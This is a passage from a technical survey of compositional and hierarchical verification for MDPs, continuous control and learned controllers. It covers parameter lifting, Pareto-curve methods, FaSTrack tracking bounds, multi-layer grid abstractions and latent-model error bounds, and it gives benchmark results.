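The tool can bound many blocks at once because they share one template with parameters such as p. Given a range of parameter values, a technique called parameter lifting computes bounds that hold for every value in the range. It lets each state of the template take its own value from the range, which turns the parameters into ordinary choices that a model checker can handle. A real block uses the same value throughout, so this freedom can only widen the bounds, and they remain sound. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) extends the technique to more kinds of parametric Markov chains, which are models without choices, and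 to more kinds of parameter ranges. It also merges steps of the chain into bigger ones, which makes the abstraction finer.

#### The refinement loop

The algorithm keeps a list of sets of blocks, which at first has one set containing every block. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Take the set with the highest priority and bound the template over the smallest range that covers all the set's parameter values.
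2. Split the set into two. If it contains only one block, compute that block's numbers exactly instead.
3. In every eighth round, solve the macro-MDP with the current intervals to get a lower and an upper bound on the overall result.
4. Stop when the lower bound is at least a chosen fraction of the upper bound, such as 0.9.

A set's priority is the width of its interval multiplied by how often the system is likely to visit its blocks. The algorithm estimates this frequency by calculating the expected number of visits to each block under the policy that currently looks best. A wide interval does no harm in a block that this policy never enters. Junges and Spaan found this weighting crucial in practice. They also analyse the most frequently visited blocks individually, without waiting for the splits to isolate them.

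The sets keep shrinking, so the loop always ends. In the worst case, every set shrinks to a single block, and the tool does the whole enumeration in addition to the work of the earlier rounds. This corresponds to CEGAR ending in the flat model, but it uses less memory because the blocks remain separate.

### How much refinement saves

Junges and Spaan tested a prototype, LEVEL-UP, on 15 models of networks, job schedulers and robots. The models would have between 10⁷ and 10⁹ states if written out in full. The prototype ran on a laptop with a memory limit of 8 GB. The table shows some of the results, with the benchmarks' own names. In the last two columns, the lower bound is at least 0.9 and 0.95 times the upper bound, respectively.

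| Model | Blocks | Enumeration | Refinement to 0.9 | Refinement to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail 12 | 236,802 | 738 s | 43 s | 130 s |
| sdn 5,8,4,4 | 23,375 | 98 s | 5 s | 15 s |
| corr 11,8,200 | 624 | 689 s | 313 s | 568 s |
| corr 13,11,50 | 768 | 21 s | 18 s | 25 s |
| sdn 5,12,4,4 | 23,375 | 62 s | 20 s | 112 s |
| netw 30,50 | 9,801 | 23 s | 33 s | 46 s |
| netw 50,80 | 9,801 | 62 s | 94 s | 112 s |

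The tool reached 0.95 on the model with 236,802 blocks after analysing only 703 of them individually. Refinement to 0.5 was faster than enumeration on all 15 models. Refinement to 0.9 was slower than enumeration on two models, and refinement to 0.95 was slower on the last four models in the table.

The two *netw* models show why refinement can be slower than enumeration. Their blocks are small, so enumeration takes little time, but their high-level models have about 440,000 and one million states. Enumeration solves the high-level model only once, while refinement solves it again every eighth round, and this repeated solving took about 60% of the running time.

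These times compare two methods that both use the hierarchy. Junges and Spaan did not time a flat check, which would run out of memory on the largest models.

For a safety proof, it is better to bound the probability of failure than the probability of success. Suppose a robot must succeed with probability 0.99 and its true success probability is 0.996. A lower bound that is 0.95 times the upper bound could be as low as 0.946, which is too low to prove that the robot meets the requirement. The true failure probability is 0.004, so even if the lower bound on failure is only 0.5 times the upper bound, the upper bound is at most 0.008, which is within the limit of 0.01. Bounding failure therefore lets an analyst stop at the stage where refinement saves the most.

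### When the best policy for a block is best overall

The macro-MDP includes only one policy for each block, which is the best one for that block by itself. The result is exact only if these local choices are also part of a best policy for the whole system. Junges and Spaan give two cases where they must be:

- The block has a single exit. The system ends up in the same place whatever it does inside, so the choices there cannot affect anything later.
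- The block offers no choices. This covers a robot that follows trained options, because the policy inside each room is then fixed.

They also allow blocks with one exit for success and one for failure, if success is always the better result. Each of the twenty rooms in a row is such a block.

The condition fails when a block has several useful exits. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a block with two exits and two policies, here called A and B. The last two columns of the table show the overall probability of success in two places where this block might occur.

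| Policy | Reaches exit 1 | Reaches exit 2 | Overall, if the rest succeeds with probability 0.8 from exit 1 and 0.3 from exit 2 | Overall, if the rest succeeds with probability 0.2 from exit 1 and 0.7 from exit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

B is better in one place and A in the other, so the block on its own does not determine which policy to use.

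Ignoring the condition is harmless for some questions and dangerous for others. A designer who wants to know how well the best controller can perform gets a number that is too low but still a valid lower bound. But when an analyst wants the highest probability of a crash with an adversary making the choices, fixing the wrong policy in a block makes that probability too low, so a "safe" verdict could be wrong.

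### Pareto curves over several exits

Watanabe and colleagues remove the restriction in their paper on string diagrams by keeping every policy that could be best in some context. A string diagram shows how blocks are connected, in sequence or side by side, possibly with loops. For each entrance of a block, their method computes a Pareto curve, which is the set of outcomes where no policy can raise the probability of reaching one exit without lowering that of reaching another. In the example above, A and B both lie on the curve, as do random mixtures of the two.

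Computing the whole curve exactly is usually too expensive, so the algorithm approximates it from both sides. It picks a weight for each exit, for example 0.8 and 0.3, and solves an ordinary model-checking problem for the policy with the highest weighted sum. The answer here is B with 0.54, which provides two facts:

- The outcome (0.6, 0.2) is achievable.
- No policy has an outcome with 0.8 × P(exit 1) + 0.3 × P(exit 2) above 0.54.

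The achievable points form an inner approximation of the curve and the limits form an outer one. The algorithm tries new weights until the gap between the two is small enough. It then replaces the block with a tiny MDP that has only the entrances, the exits, a failure state and one action for each corner point of the approximation. It joins these MDPs, computes the curve of the combination and continues until it has covered the whole system. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the inner approximations give a lower bound on the detailed model's best probability and the outer ones an upper bound.

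Small gaps in the blocks can produce a large gap in the final result. If the system passes through the blocks in one direction only, the errors roughly add up, with more weight for blocks with many exits. Loops can amplify them much more. Suppose that on each visit to a room, the robot reaches the goal with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009, returns to the previous room with probability 0.99 and otherwise fails. If the previous room always sends it back, the probability of ever reaching the goal is between 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, so a gap of 0.008 in one room becomes a gap of 0.8 in the final result. An error can also disappear, for example when it is in a room that the best policy never enters.

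#### Benchmarks

Watanabe and colleagues compared their method with a flat check by the model checker Storm, using 16 GB of memory and a 15-minute limit. The table gives their times for a gap of at most 10⁻⁴ in each block.

| Model | Detailed states | States in distinct blocks | Flat check | Pareto method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 2,000 rooms | 21 million | 42,463 | 258 s | 22 s |
| One-way grid of 10,000 dice games | 54 million | 74,424 | 170 s | 7 s |
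| One-way grid of 62,500 rooms | 660 million | 148,582 | Out of memory | 141 s |
| Two-way grid of 10,000 small rooms | 850,000 | 1,353 | 19 s | No result |

The method failed on every two-way grid, although these are by far the smallest of the models. Their rooms have doors on up to four sides, which the robot can use in both directions, and blocks with more than three exits were too hard for the method.

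The permitted gap can also greatly affect the final error. For a one-way grid of 62,500 dice games, a gap of 10⁻² per block led to a final error of 1, which made the bounds uninformative. With a gap of 10⁻⁴, the final error was 0.0007, and the running time only rose from 46 to 88 seconds. For the 62,500 rooms, the reported error is below 10⁻²², but the probability of getting through hundreds of rooms is probably tiny too, because they contain holes that trap the robot.

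#### Working backwards from the goal

A full Pareto curve includes trade-offs that no part of the system needs. Pareto caching, introduced in a later paper, avoids computing them by working backwards. If the rest of the system succeeds with probability 0.8 from one exit of a component and 0.3 from the other, the tool needs only the best policy for those two weights. If the system has loops, the weights depend on each other, so the tool updates them repeatedly, as in value iteration.

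If the same block occurs elsewhere with slightly different weights, such as (0.75, 0.3), the tool can try to reuse earlier results. Suppose it has already solved the example block for the weights (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7). Policy B achieves 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.51 with the new weights, and the limits from the earlier calculations imply that no policy can achieve more than 0.52. If a gap of 0.01 is acceptable, the tool does not have to analyse the block again.

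In practice, using the cache often takes more time than it saves. To read an upper bound from it, the tool has to solve a linear program, which can take as long as a new analysis when the block is small. On a chain with 4.9 million states, the version that reuses results only for identical weights took 13 seconds. The version with approximate reuse took 47 seconds, 26 of them spent reading the cache. Approximate results can also slow convergence. On a two-way grid of large rooms, the cache supplied results for two-thirds of the requests, but the tool made 1,500 requests instead of 206. It still finished in 58 seconds instead of 84, because each analysis it avoided would have taken a long time.

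Working backwards also made some two-way grids solvable. Without approximate reuse, the method solved the grid of 10,000 small rooms in 32 seconds, but a flat check on the same machine took 15 seconds. Watanabe and colleagues prove that if the algorithm stops, its answer is within the required precision, but they have no proof that it always stops.

#### Returning to the charger forever

The Pareto methods compute the probability of reaching a target once. An operator may also want a robot to keep returning to its charger for as long as it runs. This is a Büchi objective, which requires visiting certain states infinitely often. In *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, Van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) ask whether some policy meets such an objective with probability 1.

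The answer to this question depends only on whether each probability is zero. The tool considers the policies that never leave the robot stuck in a block with no way to reach an exit or a charger. For each policy, it needs to record only the set of exits the robot might reach and whether it might pass a charger on the way. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that this information is enough to decide the question for the whole system. However, a block with n exits has 2ⁿ possible sets of exits, so four exits give at most 16 sets, and the 24 exit states of the wide doorway would give about 17 million.

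Their faster algorithm runs in polynomial time because it never lists the sets. If two policies are free of dead ends, a policy that chooses randomly between them is too, and it might reach any exit that either of them might reach. Each entrance therefore has one most permissive policy. The algorithm starts with these policies and finds the entrances from which the robot can never get to a charger. It forbids those entrances, recomputes the policies and repeats until nothing changes. Mixing policies would not help in the same way with ordinary probabilities, because it only averages their outcomes.

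The result is theoretical, and the requirement is strict. No policy can keep returning to the charger forever with probability 1 if every route there carries even a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash.

### Dividing a model that has no given hierarchy

All these methods need someone to supply the blocks. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2026) presents SHARP, a tool that divides an arbitrary MDP into blocks. It can cut a map into squares, group states by a progress counter or group states that can all reach each other. SHARP solves each block by value iteration, holding the values of neighbouring states fixed, and passes the results to the neighbouring blocks. It solves a block again if the values at its boundary have changed enough, and divides a block further if the values within it differ widely.

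SHARP changes only the order in which it updates the states. It never merges states or builds a smaller high-level model, so it needs at least as much memory as a flat check. On warehouse models with about a million states, it used 17 to 20 GB, while the model checker PRISM used 5 to 7 GB. Evangelidis and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the way PRISM's Java code stores data.

| Model | States | PRISM | SHARP |
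|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with one wall, highest success probability | 1.05 million | 47 s | 39 s |
| Warehouse with one wall, lowest expected time | 1.05 million | 113 s | 65 s |
| Sixteen arenas in sequence | 788,000 | 296 s | 153 s |
| Wireless network protocol | 97,000 | 0.05 s | 5.3 s |

SHARP was at most about twice as fast as PRISM, except when PRISM ran its optional precomputation for the success probability. That raised PRISM's time to more than 120 seconds and made SHARP three times as fast. On the wireless protocol, SHARP was about 100 times slower, because the stations share variables and every block depends on many others.

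Refinement contributed almost nothing to the gains. The fastest settings for the warehouse divided it into 64 blocks and never split any of them. Splitting helped when the researchers deliberately drew the blocks badly, with walls running through them, and limited the work on each block. In that case, splitting the blocks deeply enough reduced the error from 21.6% to 0.04%.

Evangelidis and colleagues also prove that the error in a success probability is at most (ε + η)/α. Here ε is the precision within each block, η is the largest change in a boundary value that SHARP has left unprocessed, and α is the lowest probability, over all states and actions, that the run ends in the next step by reaching the goal or failing. In the warehouse experiments, ε was 10⁻⁶, η could be up to 0.001 and α was 0.0005. The bound is therefore about 2, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ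 by more than 1. The actual results were far more accurate, and on a smaller warehouse they differed from PRISM's by less than 10⁻⁶. But to guarantee an error of at most 0.01, an analyst would have to reduce ε + η to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

### Where the savings come from

SHARP and the Pareto method both divide a model into blocks, but SHARP gains a factor of two, while the Pareto method can gain a factor of ten or more. The difference is probably due to repetition. The grid of 62,500 rooms contains only 14 different blocks, so the Pareto method analyses 148,582 states instead of 660 million. SHARP has to process every state of the warehouse because it treats each block as unique. The blocks in LEVEL-UP's models are similar but not identical, and templates let the tool treat thousands of them as one until the analysis has to distinguish them.

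Repetition does not help if the blocks have too many exits. The two-way grid of small rooms repeats its blocks about as often as the chain of 2,000 rooms, but the Pareto method could not solve it. LEVEL-UP also saves work by leaving rarely visited blocks imprecise, but only if the system spends most of its time in a small part of the model. These benchmarks suggest that a flat check is a reasonable first choice if nearly every block is different and the flat model fits in memory.

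## Physical systems with a simple planner above a tracking controller

A flat check won't work for a drone or a car, because position, speed and tilt vary continuously and the detailed model has infinitely many states. Engineers usually control such machines in two layers. A planner picks a path for a very simple model of the vehicle, often just a moving point, and a tracking controller makes the real vehicle follow that path. A safety proof must then bound how far the real vehicle can stray from the simple model.

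### Why continuous systems need a distance

The simulation relations described earlier require an exact coarse counterpart for every detailed move. A drone almost never exactly matches a coarse model that treats it as a moving point. The point can turn a right angle at full speed, but the drone has to tilt first and will overshoot the corner. Even if the two matched in still air, a slight breeze would separate them.

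So for continuous systems, researchers require only that the drone stay close to the planner's point. If the drone's centre is always within ε of the point, and the planner keeps the point further than ε plus the drone's radius from every obstacle, the drone cannot hit anything. Once researchers have established ε, they can prove this without considering the drone's full dynamics.

### Simulation functions and interfaces

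Girard and Pappas (2006), in *Hierarchical Control using Approximate Simulation Relations*, showed how to establish ε. Their method uses two functions. The interface turns a coarse command, such as "move east at 0.5 m/s", into a detailed one, such as motor settings, given the current states of both systems. The simulation function V assigns a number to each pair of a detailed state x and a coarse state z. It has to meet two conditions:

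- V(x, z) is at least the distance between the two systems' outputs, which are usually their positions.
- Under the interface, V decreases whenever V(x, z) > γ(‖w‖), where ‖w‖ is the size of the coarse command and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0.

It follows that at every time t

distance at time t ≤ max( V at the start, γ(largest coarse command) )

because V can never rise above a level at which it is always decreasing. The bound has no time limit and does not grow with the length of the run, unlike the kε bound for errors in a step model. The interface continually corrects the error, so it does not accumulate.

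Suppose a robot follows a guide point that moves at up to 0.5 m/s. The interface drives the robot toward the point at 2V m/s, where V is the distance between them in metres. The point can widen the gap by at most 0.5 m/s, so V decreases whenever it exceeds 0.25 m. A robot that starts at the guide point therefore always stays within 0.25 m of it. A wind that pushes the robot at up to 0.1 m/s raises the bound to (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 m. *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (2020) extends the general theory to disturbances of this kind.

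This bound depends on the motors being able to carry out the interface's commands. At a distance of 0.3 m, the robot has to drive at 0.6 m/s. If its top speed were 0.55 m/s, the point could move against the wind and pull away from the robot at 0.05 m/s, and no bound would hold for all time.

The bound falls to 0.05 m with a better interface, in which the robot also adds the guide point's velocity to its own command, because the wind is then the only thing that pushes the two apart. A real robot cannot change its velocity instantly, so its bound would be larger.

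#### Finding the functions

V and the interface are hard to find for a realistic vehicle. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems*, gave a procedure that finds both and constructs the coarse model, for linear systems that some feedback controller can stabilise. For large systems made of connected parts, Rungger and Zamani (2015), in *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems*, built the simulation function from those of the parts, under a condition that limits how strongly the parts affect each other. For example, if two robots carry a table, and each strays 0.1 m on its own and also picks up half of the other's error, their errors settle at no more than 0.2 m. If each picked up all of the other's error, their errors would have no limit.

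Two papers from April 2026 extend the theory. *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) shows how to construct the coarse model and the interface for nonlinear systems, provided that the detailed system can be stabilised and meets some extra conditions. Its guarantee holds only within a limited region of states.

*Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (2026) instead compares the detailed state with a target that depends on the coarse command as well as the coarse state. For a robot, this means comparing its position with the guide point's position and its velocity with the velocity the planner has just commanded. The proof also includes a check that the interface never commands more than the actuators can deliver, an assumption that failed for the robot with a top speed of 0.55 m/s.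 Both papers advance the theory, but their methods still need an accurate detailed model.

### FaSTrack

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) computes the bound numerically, so nobody has to guess a simulation function. It treats tracking as a pursuit game in which a detailed model of the real vehicle moves to reduce its distance from the simple planning model, while the planning model and the wind act to increase it. The resulting bound holds for the worst possible planner, and therefore for any planner and any path, so it can be computed once, before the obstacles' locations are known.

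The computation uses the relative state r, which combines the vehicle's position relative to the planning model with the vehicle's own speed, tilt and so on. For each r, it finds

V(r) = the largest distance that ever occurs, if the game starts at r and both sides play as well as possible

If the vehicle is agile enough, V settles to a fixed function as the time horizon grows. The lowest value of V is the smallest limit within which the vehicle can always keep its error, and the set of relative states with that value is the tracking error bound. A vehicle that starts inside this set can always stay in it. The slope of V also gives the best command in each relative state, and the researchers store these commands in a table as a safety controller.

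In operation, the system repeats these steps:

1. Detect nearby obstacles and enlarge each one by the tracking error bound.
2. Plan a path for the simple model around the enlarged obstacles.
3. Compute the vehicle's position relative to the plan. If it is near the edge of the bound, use the safety controller. Otherwise any controller will do, for example one that saves fuel.

Herbert and colleagues simulated a four-rotor drone described by ten variables. The planning model was a point in three dimensions that could move at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, and wind could push the drone at up to 0.1 m/s along each axis. The tracking error bound was 0.81 m in each direction. Each iteration took about 25 ms on a desktop computer, including 5 ms for the safety controller, and the drone needed a new command only every 100 ms. To detect obstacles early enough, the drone's sensors must reach at least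 twice the bound plus one planning step, according to the paper's formula. That is about 1.67 m, and the simulated sensor had a range of 2 m.

#### What the bound costs

In a longer paper also called *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) tested three pairs of models. The paper gives no unit of length for the car example.

| Tracking model | Planning model | Error bound | Largest error in simulation | Computation in advance | Planning time per iteration |
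|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 5 variables | Car at constant speed, 3 variables | 0.065 | About 0.05 | 23 hours, 2 GB | 66 ms |
| Quadrotor, 10 variables | Point with limited speed, 3 variables | 0.9 m | Below 0.9 m | 12 hours, 0.3 GB | 5 ms |
| Quadrotor, 8 variables | Point with limited acceleration, 4 variables | 1.11 m at first, then growing | Below 0.45 m | 30 hours, 17 GB | 370 ms |

State explosion limits what can be computed in advance. The car's grid has about 55 million points, and adding a sixth variable with 30 values would bring it to 1.6 billion. Chen and colleagues say that five variables are about the most the method can handle. The quadrotors have more variables, but near hover they move independently along each axis, so the researchers could split the problem into parts with at most four variables each. The problem would probably be harder to split this way for a vehicle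 that banks steeply.

In the last row, V never settles because the vehicle cannot keep up with the planning model indefinitely. The method still gives a bound, which grows by a known amount over time. The planner can use a small margin for the next moment and larger ones for later, then return to the small one if the vehicle has stayed close. A test flight took 13.4 seconds this way, compared with 14.6 seconds using the largest margin throughout.

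Enlarging the obstacles guarantees safety but may leave no path to the goal. The planner must also aim for a reduced version of the goal, so that the vehicle is inside the real goal when the point reaches the reduced one. With a bound of 0.9 m, a goal less than 1.8 m across has no reduced version.

### A corridor that the planner refuses

Suppose the robot with the 0.3 m bound has a radius of 0.25 m and comes to a corridor 1 m wide. The planner has to keep the guide point at least 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 m from each wall, which requires a width of 1.1 m, so it finds no path through the corridor.

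The robot could in fact drive through the corridor. When the guide point moves straight down the middle, the robot lags up to 0.3 m behind it, but the lag is along the corridor. Only a crosswind pushes the robot sideways, by at most 0.1/2 = 0.05 m. Its sides are 0.25 m from the walls when it is centred, so at least 0.2 m of clearance remains on each side. The bound is correct, but it covers every manoeuvre the planner might attempt, including sharp turns that the robot would not need in the corridor.

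Slowing the guide point to 0.3 m/s solves the problem, because the bound becomes (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2 m and the planner needs a width of only 0.9 m. The guide point has to slow down before the entrance, because the robot may be 0.3 m away from it when it starts to slow, and that distance takes about 0.35 seconds to fall to the 0.25 m that the corridor allows. A designer could therefore give the planner a fast mode for open areas and a slow mode for tight spaces, each with its own bound, and a rule for switching between them.

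A refusal like this is the continuous version of a false alarm. It is easy to recognise because the planner finds no path, or takes a long detour, where a person with a remote control could drive straight through.

### Coarse grids where possible, fine grids where necessary

Another approach divides the continuous states into a grid of cells, which gives a finite model that ordinary algorithms can handle. Each transition is a may transition for one command held for a time step τ. A command can lead to several possible next cells because of disturbances and the unknown position within the current cell, so an algorithm looks for a controller that succeeds whichever of these occurs. This controller also succeeds on the real system because the model over-approximates the system's behavior and the controller only needs to know the current cell.

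Choosing the cell size is difficult. With large cells, a command can lead to so many next cells that no controller works. But halving the cell width in a model with three variables multiplies the number of cells by eight.

*Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) uses several grids at once. Each successive layer has cells twice as wide and time steps twice as long. The algorithm tries the coarsest layer first and uses finer ones only where the coarse one fails, typically near obstacles. It also computes transitions in the finer layers only when the search reaches them, which is the idea behind lazy abstraction for software.

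Because the layers have different time steps, no layer simulates another, and each is related only to the real system. The algorithm therefore stores all results on the finest grid and converts them when it switches layers. Hsu and colleagues prove that the combined controller is sound at the sampling instants and works from every state where a controller for the finest grid alone would work.

They tested the method on a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled robot with a position and a heading. The robot had to reach a target among obstacles.

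| Method | Computing transitions | Finding the controller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest grid only | 2,590 s | 818 s | 3,408 s |
| Three layers, all computed in advance | 2,628 s | 73 s | 2,701 s |
| Three layers, computed when needed | 588 s | 21 s | 609 s |

The layers made the search for a controller 11 times faster, but most of the computing time went to transitions, so the total time hardly fell until the algorithm computed only the transitions it needed. The time saved also depends on how open the area is. With 20 obstacles, the algorithm had to compute the whole finest layer and was slightly slower than computing everything in advance. LEVEL-UP has the same weakness when the system visits most of its blocks often.

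*Safety Controller Synthesis for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems* predates these algorithms. It also tries long time steps first and shorter ones only when safety requires them, but it applies to a narrower class of systems. In *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018) improved on their earlier method for safety properties. The earlier method used coarse cells only if they formed a safe region by themselves. The new algorithm goes through all the layers repeatedly, so a coarse cell can count as safe if it leads to fine cells that are safe. When six layers were used on a voltage converter, the two coarsest covered most of the safe region. Layers beyond the seventh were too coarse to contribute.

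These guarantees assume fixed limits on the disturbance. *Specification-Guided Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Systems* (Van Huijgevoort, Wang and colleagues, 2024) develops a multi-layered approach for systems with random disturbances, aiming for a high probability of success instead of certainty.

### Between one check and the next

Hsu and colleagues note that methods of this kind commonly ensure safety only at the end of each time step, and rely on the grid and time steps being chosen so that the system stays safe in between. A safety violation within a time step is the continuous version of the robot crossing a forklift lane in the middle of an option.

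A vehicle moving at 5 m/s with a check every 0.2 s travels 1 m between checks, so it could pass through a thin wall and still be in a safe position at every check. The analyst can rule this out by enlarging every obstacle by an extra 0.5 m. Every moment is within 0.1 s of a check, so the vehicle is always within 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 m of a checked position. If every checked position is outside the enlarged obstacles, the vehicle never touches the original ones.

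This argument uses the checks before and after each moment, so it suits a proof about the whole run, but a monitor during the run has only the checks made so far. After a successful check, the vehicle can travel a full metre before the next one, and it also needs room to brake.

The margin grows in proportion to the time step, so it matters most in the coarse layers. In the converter example, the finest step is 0.0625 s and the sixth layer's step is 32 times as long, or 2 s. With a 2 s step, a vehicle moving at 5 m/s would need a margin of 5 m. Long steps therefore lose much of their advantage unless the analyst replaces this crude margin by computing all the positions the vehicle can pass through during a step, which takes more work.

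FaSTrack's theory also assumes continuous control, and Herbert and colleagues refer to other methods for handling the delay between commands. An engineer who uses the published bound with a controller that acts every 100 ms has to account for that delay separately.

### Slow planning with fast safety control

Multi-rate designs shorten the time between checks without making the planner faster. *Multi-Rate Control Design Leveraging Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control Policies* (Rosolia and Ames, 2020) combines a slow planner with a fast low-level controller. The planner uses model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the next stretch of the path using a simplified model. The low-level controller uses the full nonlinear model and a control barrier function.

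A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. The controller accepts only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

for some positive constant α. As the system gets closer to the edge, h has to fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. Suppose h is the distance to a wall and α is 1 per second. The robot may then approach at 1 m/s from a metre away, but at only 0.1 m/s from 10 cm away. If the planner requests a faster approach, the controller uses the closest acceptable command. For a vehicle that needs time to brake, h has to take its speed into account as well.

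Rosolia and Ames give conditions under which the combined system keeps satisfying its constraints from one planning update to the next. When the planning model is linear and the detailed model depends linearly on the command, both layers only need to solve convex optimisation problems, which computers can do quickly. Rosolia and Ames demonstrate the design on a simulated example.

If the low-level controller runs every 0.01 s, the vehicle at 5 m/s moves only 5 cm between commands, and the extra margin in a proof falls from 0.5 m to 2.5 cm. The planner can still take 0.2 s or longer. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) explains that neither layer is enough alone, because only the slow layer takes the future into account and only the fast layer uses the full dynamics. A robot with only a barrier function could drive into a dead end and stop there, safe but unable to reach its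 goal.

Motor limits are again a difficulty, because the controller may have no acceptable command left when it needs one. *Multi-rate Control Design under Input Constraints via Fixed-Time Barrier Functions* (2021) addresses this with barrier functions that also bring the system into a given region within a fixed time. If that time ends before the next planning update, the planner can rely on the system being in the region when it updates.

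### When the disturbance exceeds its limit

All these guarantees assume a limit on the disturbance, which real wind can exceed. In the guide-point example, a wind of 0.2 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s raises the bound from 0.3 to 0.35 m. The planner still keeps the point 0.55 m from obstacles, but the robot now needs 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6 m, so the proof no longer rules out a crash. If the robot's top speed is 0.6 m/s, it falls another 0.1 m behind every second while the guide point moves into this wind at full speed, and no fixed margin is enough.

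This usually shows in operation, because the controller computes the distance between vehicle and plan at every step. A distance beyond the bound proves some assumption wrong. Smaller distances can give an earlier warning. In the simulation of the eight-variable quadrotor, the distance stayed below 0.45 m and the bound was at least 1.11 m, so distances that regularly reached 0.9 m would suggest stronger wind or a weaker motor than the model assumes. A safety controller that takes over increasingly often is another warning. On a grid, the corresponding sign is a vehicle that arrives in a cell that is not on the list of possible next cells.

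The system can respond by stopping or by switching to a larger bound that engineers have computed in advance for stronger wind. Herbert and colleagues mention that a system could have several safety controllers for different sizes of disturbance. The system has to switch before the vehicle leaves the old bound, and the planner needs enough room to use the new one.

Sensor errors are harder to notice. Chen and colleagues list their assumptions of perfect sensing and a perfectly accurate tracking model as limitations. If the position sensor is wrong by 0.1 m, the computed distance can stay within 0.3 m while the true distance is 0.4 m. The controller's records then look normal, and only a second sensor or contact with a wall would reveal the error.

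An analyst can include the risk of strong wind in the overall guarantee. If the wind stays within its limit throughout 999 of every 1,000 runs, and the other assumptions hold, the probability of a safe run is at least 0.999. The 0.999 comes from weather records, and the tracking proof cannot raise it.

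## Learned controllers and learned models of each block

The tracking bounds for drones and cars rely on equations for the vehicle's motion. Nobody has such equations for a robot that steers by camera images through a warehouse full of forklifts and people. Engineers can still train a neural network policy to cross each room by trial and error in a simulator, but a proof also requires a measure of how reliably it does so. One approach learns a small model of each room along with the policy and measures how wrong that model is. Another learns a certificate, a function whose properties prove that the policy works, but this approach still requires equations of motion.

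### A small model learned with each policy

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, assume that an engineer has a map of the rooms and a simulator, but no transition probabilities. For each exit direction, they train a policy to leave the room that way without entering a bad state. The detailed states are far too numerous for a model checker. In one test environment, based on the video game Doom, the agent receives a 60 × 45 pixel image and its speed, angle and health.

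A neural network φ compresses each detailed state s into a latent state φ(s). The grid world has 2¹³ = 8,192 latent states and Doom has 2¹⁴ = 16,384. A second network gives the probabilities P̄ of moving between latent states. The policy takes only the latent state as input, so it can run in both the latent model and the real room. A tool can compute the policy's value in the latent model exactly.

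Earlier methods first trained a policy on the detailed states and then copied it into a smaller model, a process called distillation. Delgrange and colleagues' algorithm, WAE-DQN, trains everything together by repeating three steps:

1. Act in the simulator and store the transitions.
2. Adjust φ and P̄ so that the latent model predicts the stored transitions better.
3. Improve the policy with DQN, a standard algorithm in which a network estimates the future reward of each action.

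Two detailed states with the same latent state get the same action and the same predicted future, even if one is much riskier than the other. The theory assumes only that φ never maps a bad state or a target state to the same latent state as an ordinary one.

#### The planner above the rooms

Each state of the high-level model records the room the robot is entering and the room it came from, and each action is a choice of exit. The state includes the previous room because the best exit can depend on it, as in Cipollone and colleagues' second-order MDP. The probability of a successful crossing is the policy's discounted reach-avoid value, averaged over the states in which the robot enters from the previous room. The remaining probability goes to a failure state. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, if these probabilities are exact, a plan has the same value in the high-level model as in the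 detailed system.

This result assumes that the distribution of entry states depends only on the door and not on how the robot left the previous room. It therefore doesn't cover the earlier example of a robot that always keeps to the edge of the doorway. Contracts like those of Neary and colleagues avoid this assumption by using the worst entry state.

### From the transition loss to a bound on value

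The latent model is useful for verification only if its error is bounded. Delgrange and colleagues measure the error with the transition loss L. For each state and action, they compare the true distribution of the next latent state with the one that P̄ predicts. If the true probabilities of two latent states are 0.5 and 0.5 and P̄ gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.1. L is the average error over the states and actions that occur while the policy runs. The ε in the earlier calculation of accumulated errors was the largest error in any step, so a small L is a weaker guarantee than a small ε.

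Two bounds follow. Averaged over the states that the robot visits,

|true value − latent value| ≤ γL / (1 − γ)

and from the start of an episode,

|true value − latent value| ≤ L / (ξ(1 − γ))

where 1/ξ is the average length of an episode. The second bound is larger because the robot is at the start only once per episode, so a big error there can hide in a small average.

With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 100 steps, the second bound is 10,000 times L. To guarantee the value to within 0.01, L must be at most one in a million.

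#### Estimating the loss

Nobody can compute L directly because the true probabilities are unknown. Delgrange and colleagues instead run the policy in the simulator and average the quantity

1 − P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), a)

over the transitions from s to s′. This gives a PAC bound, an error limit that holds with a stated confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, 14,979 transitions are enough to say with 95% confidence that L is at most the estimate plus 0.01.

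The margin of 0.01 is too wide, because even if the estimate were zero, the bound on the value from the start would be at least 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is uninformative. Reducing the margin to one in a million would take 1.5 trillion transitions.

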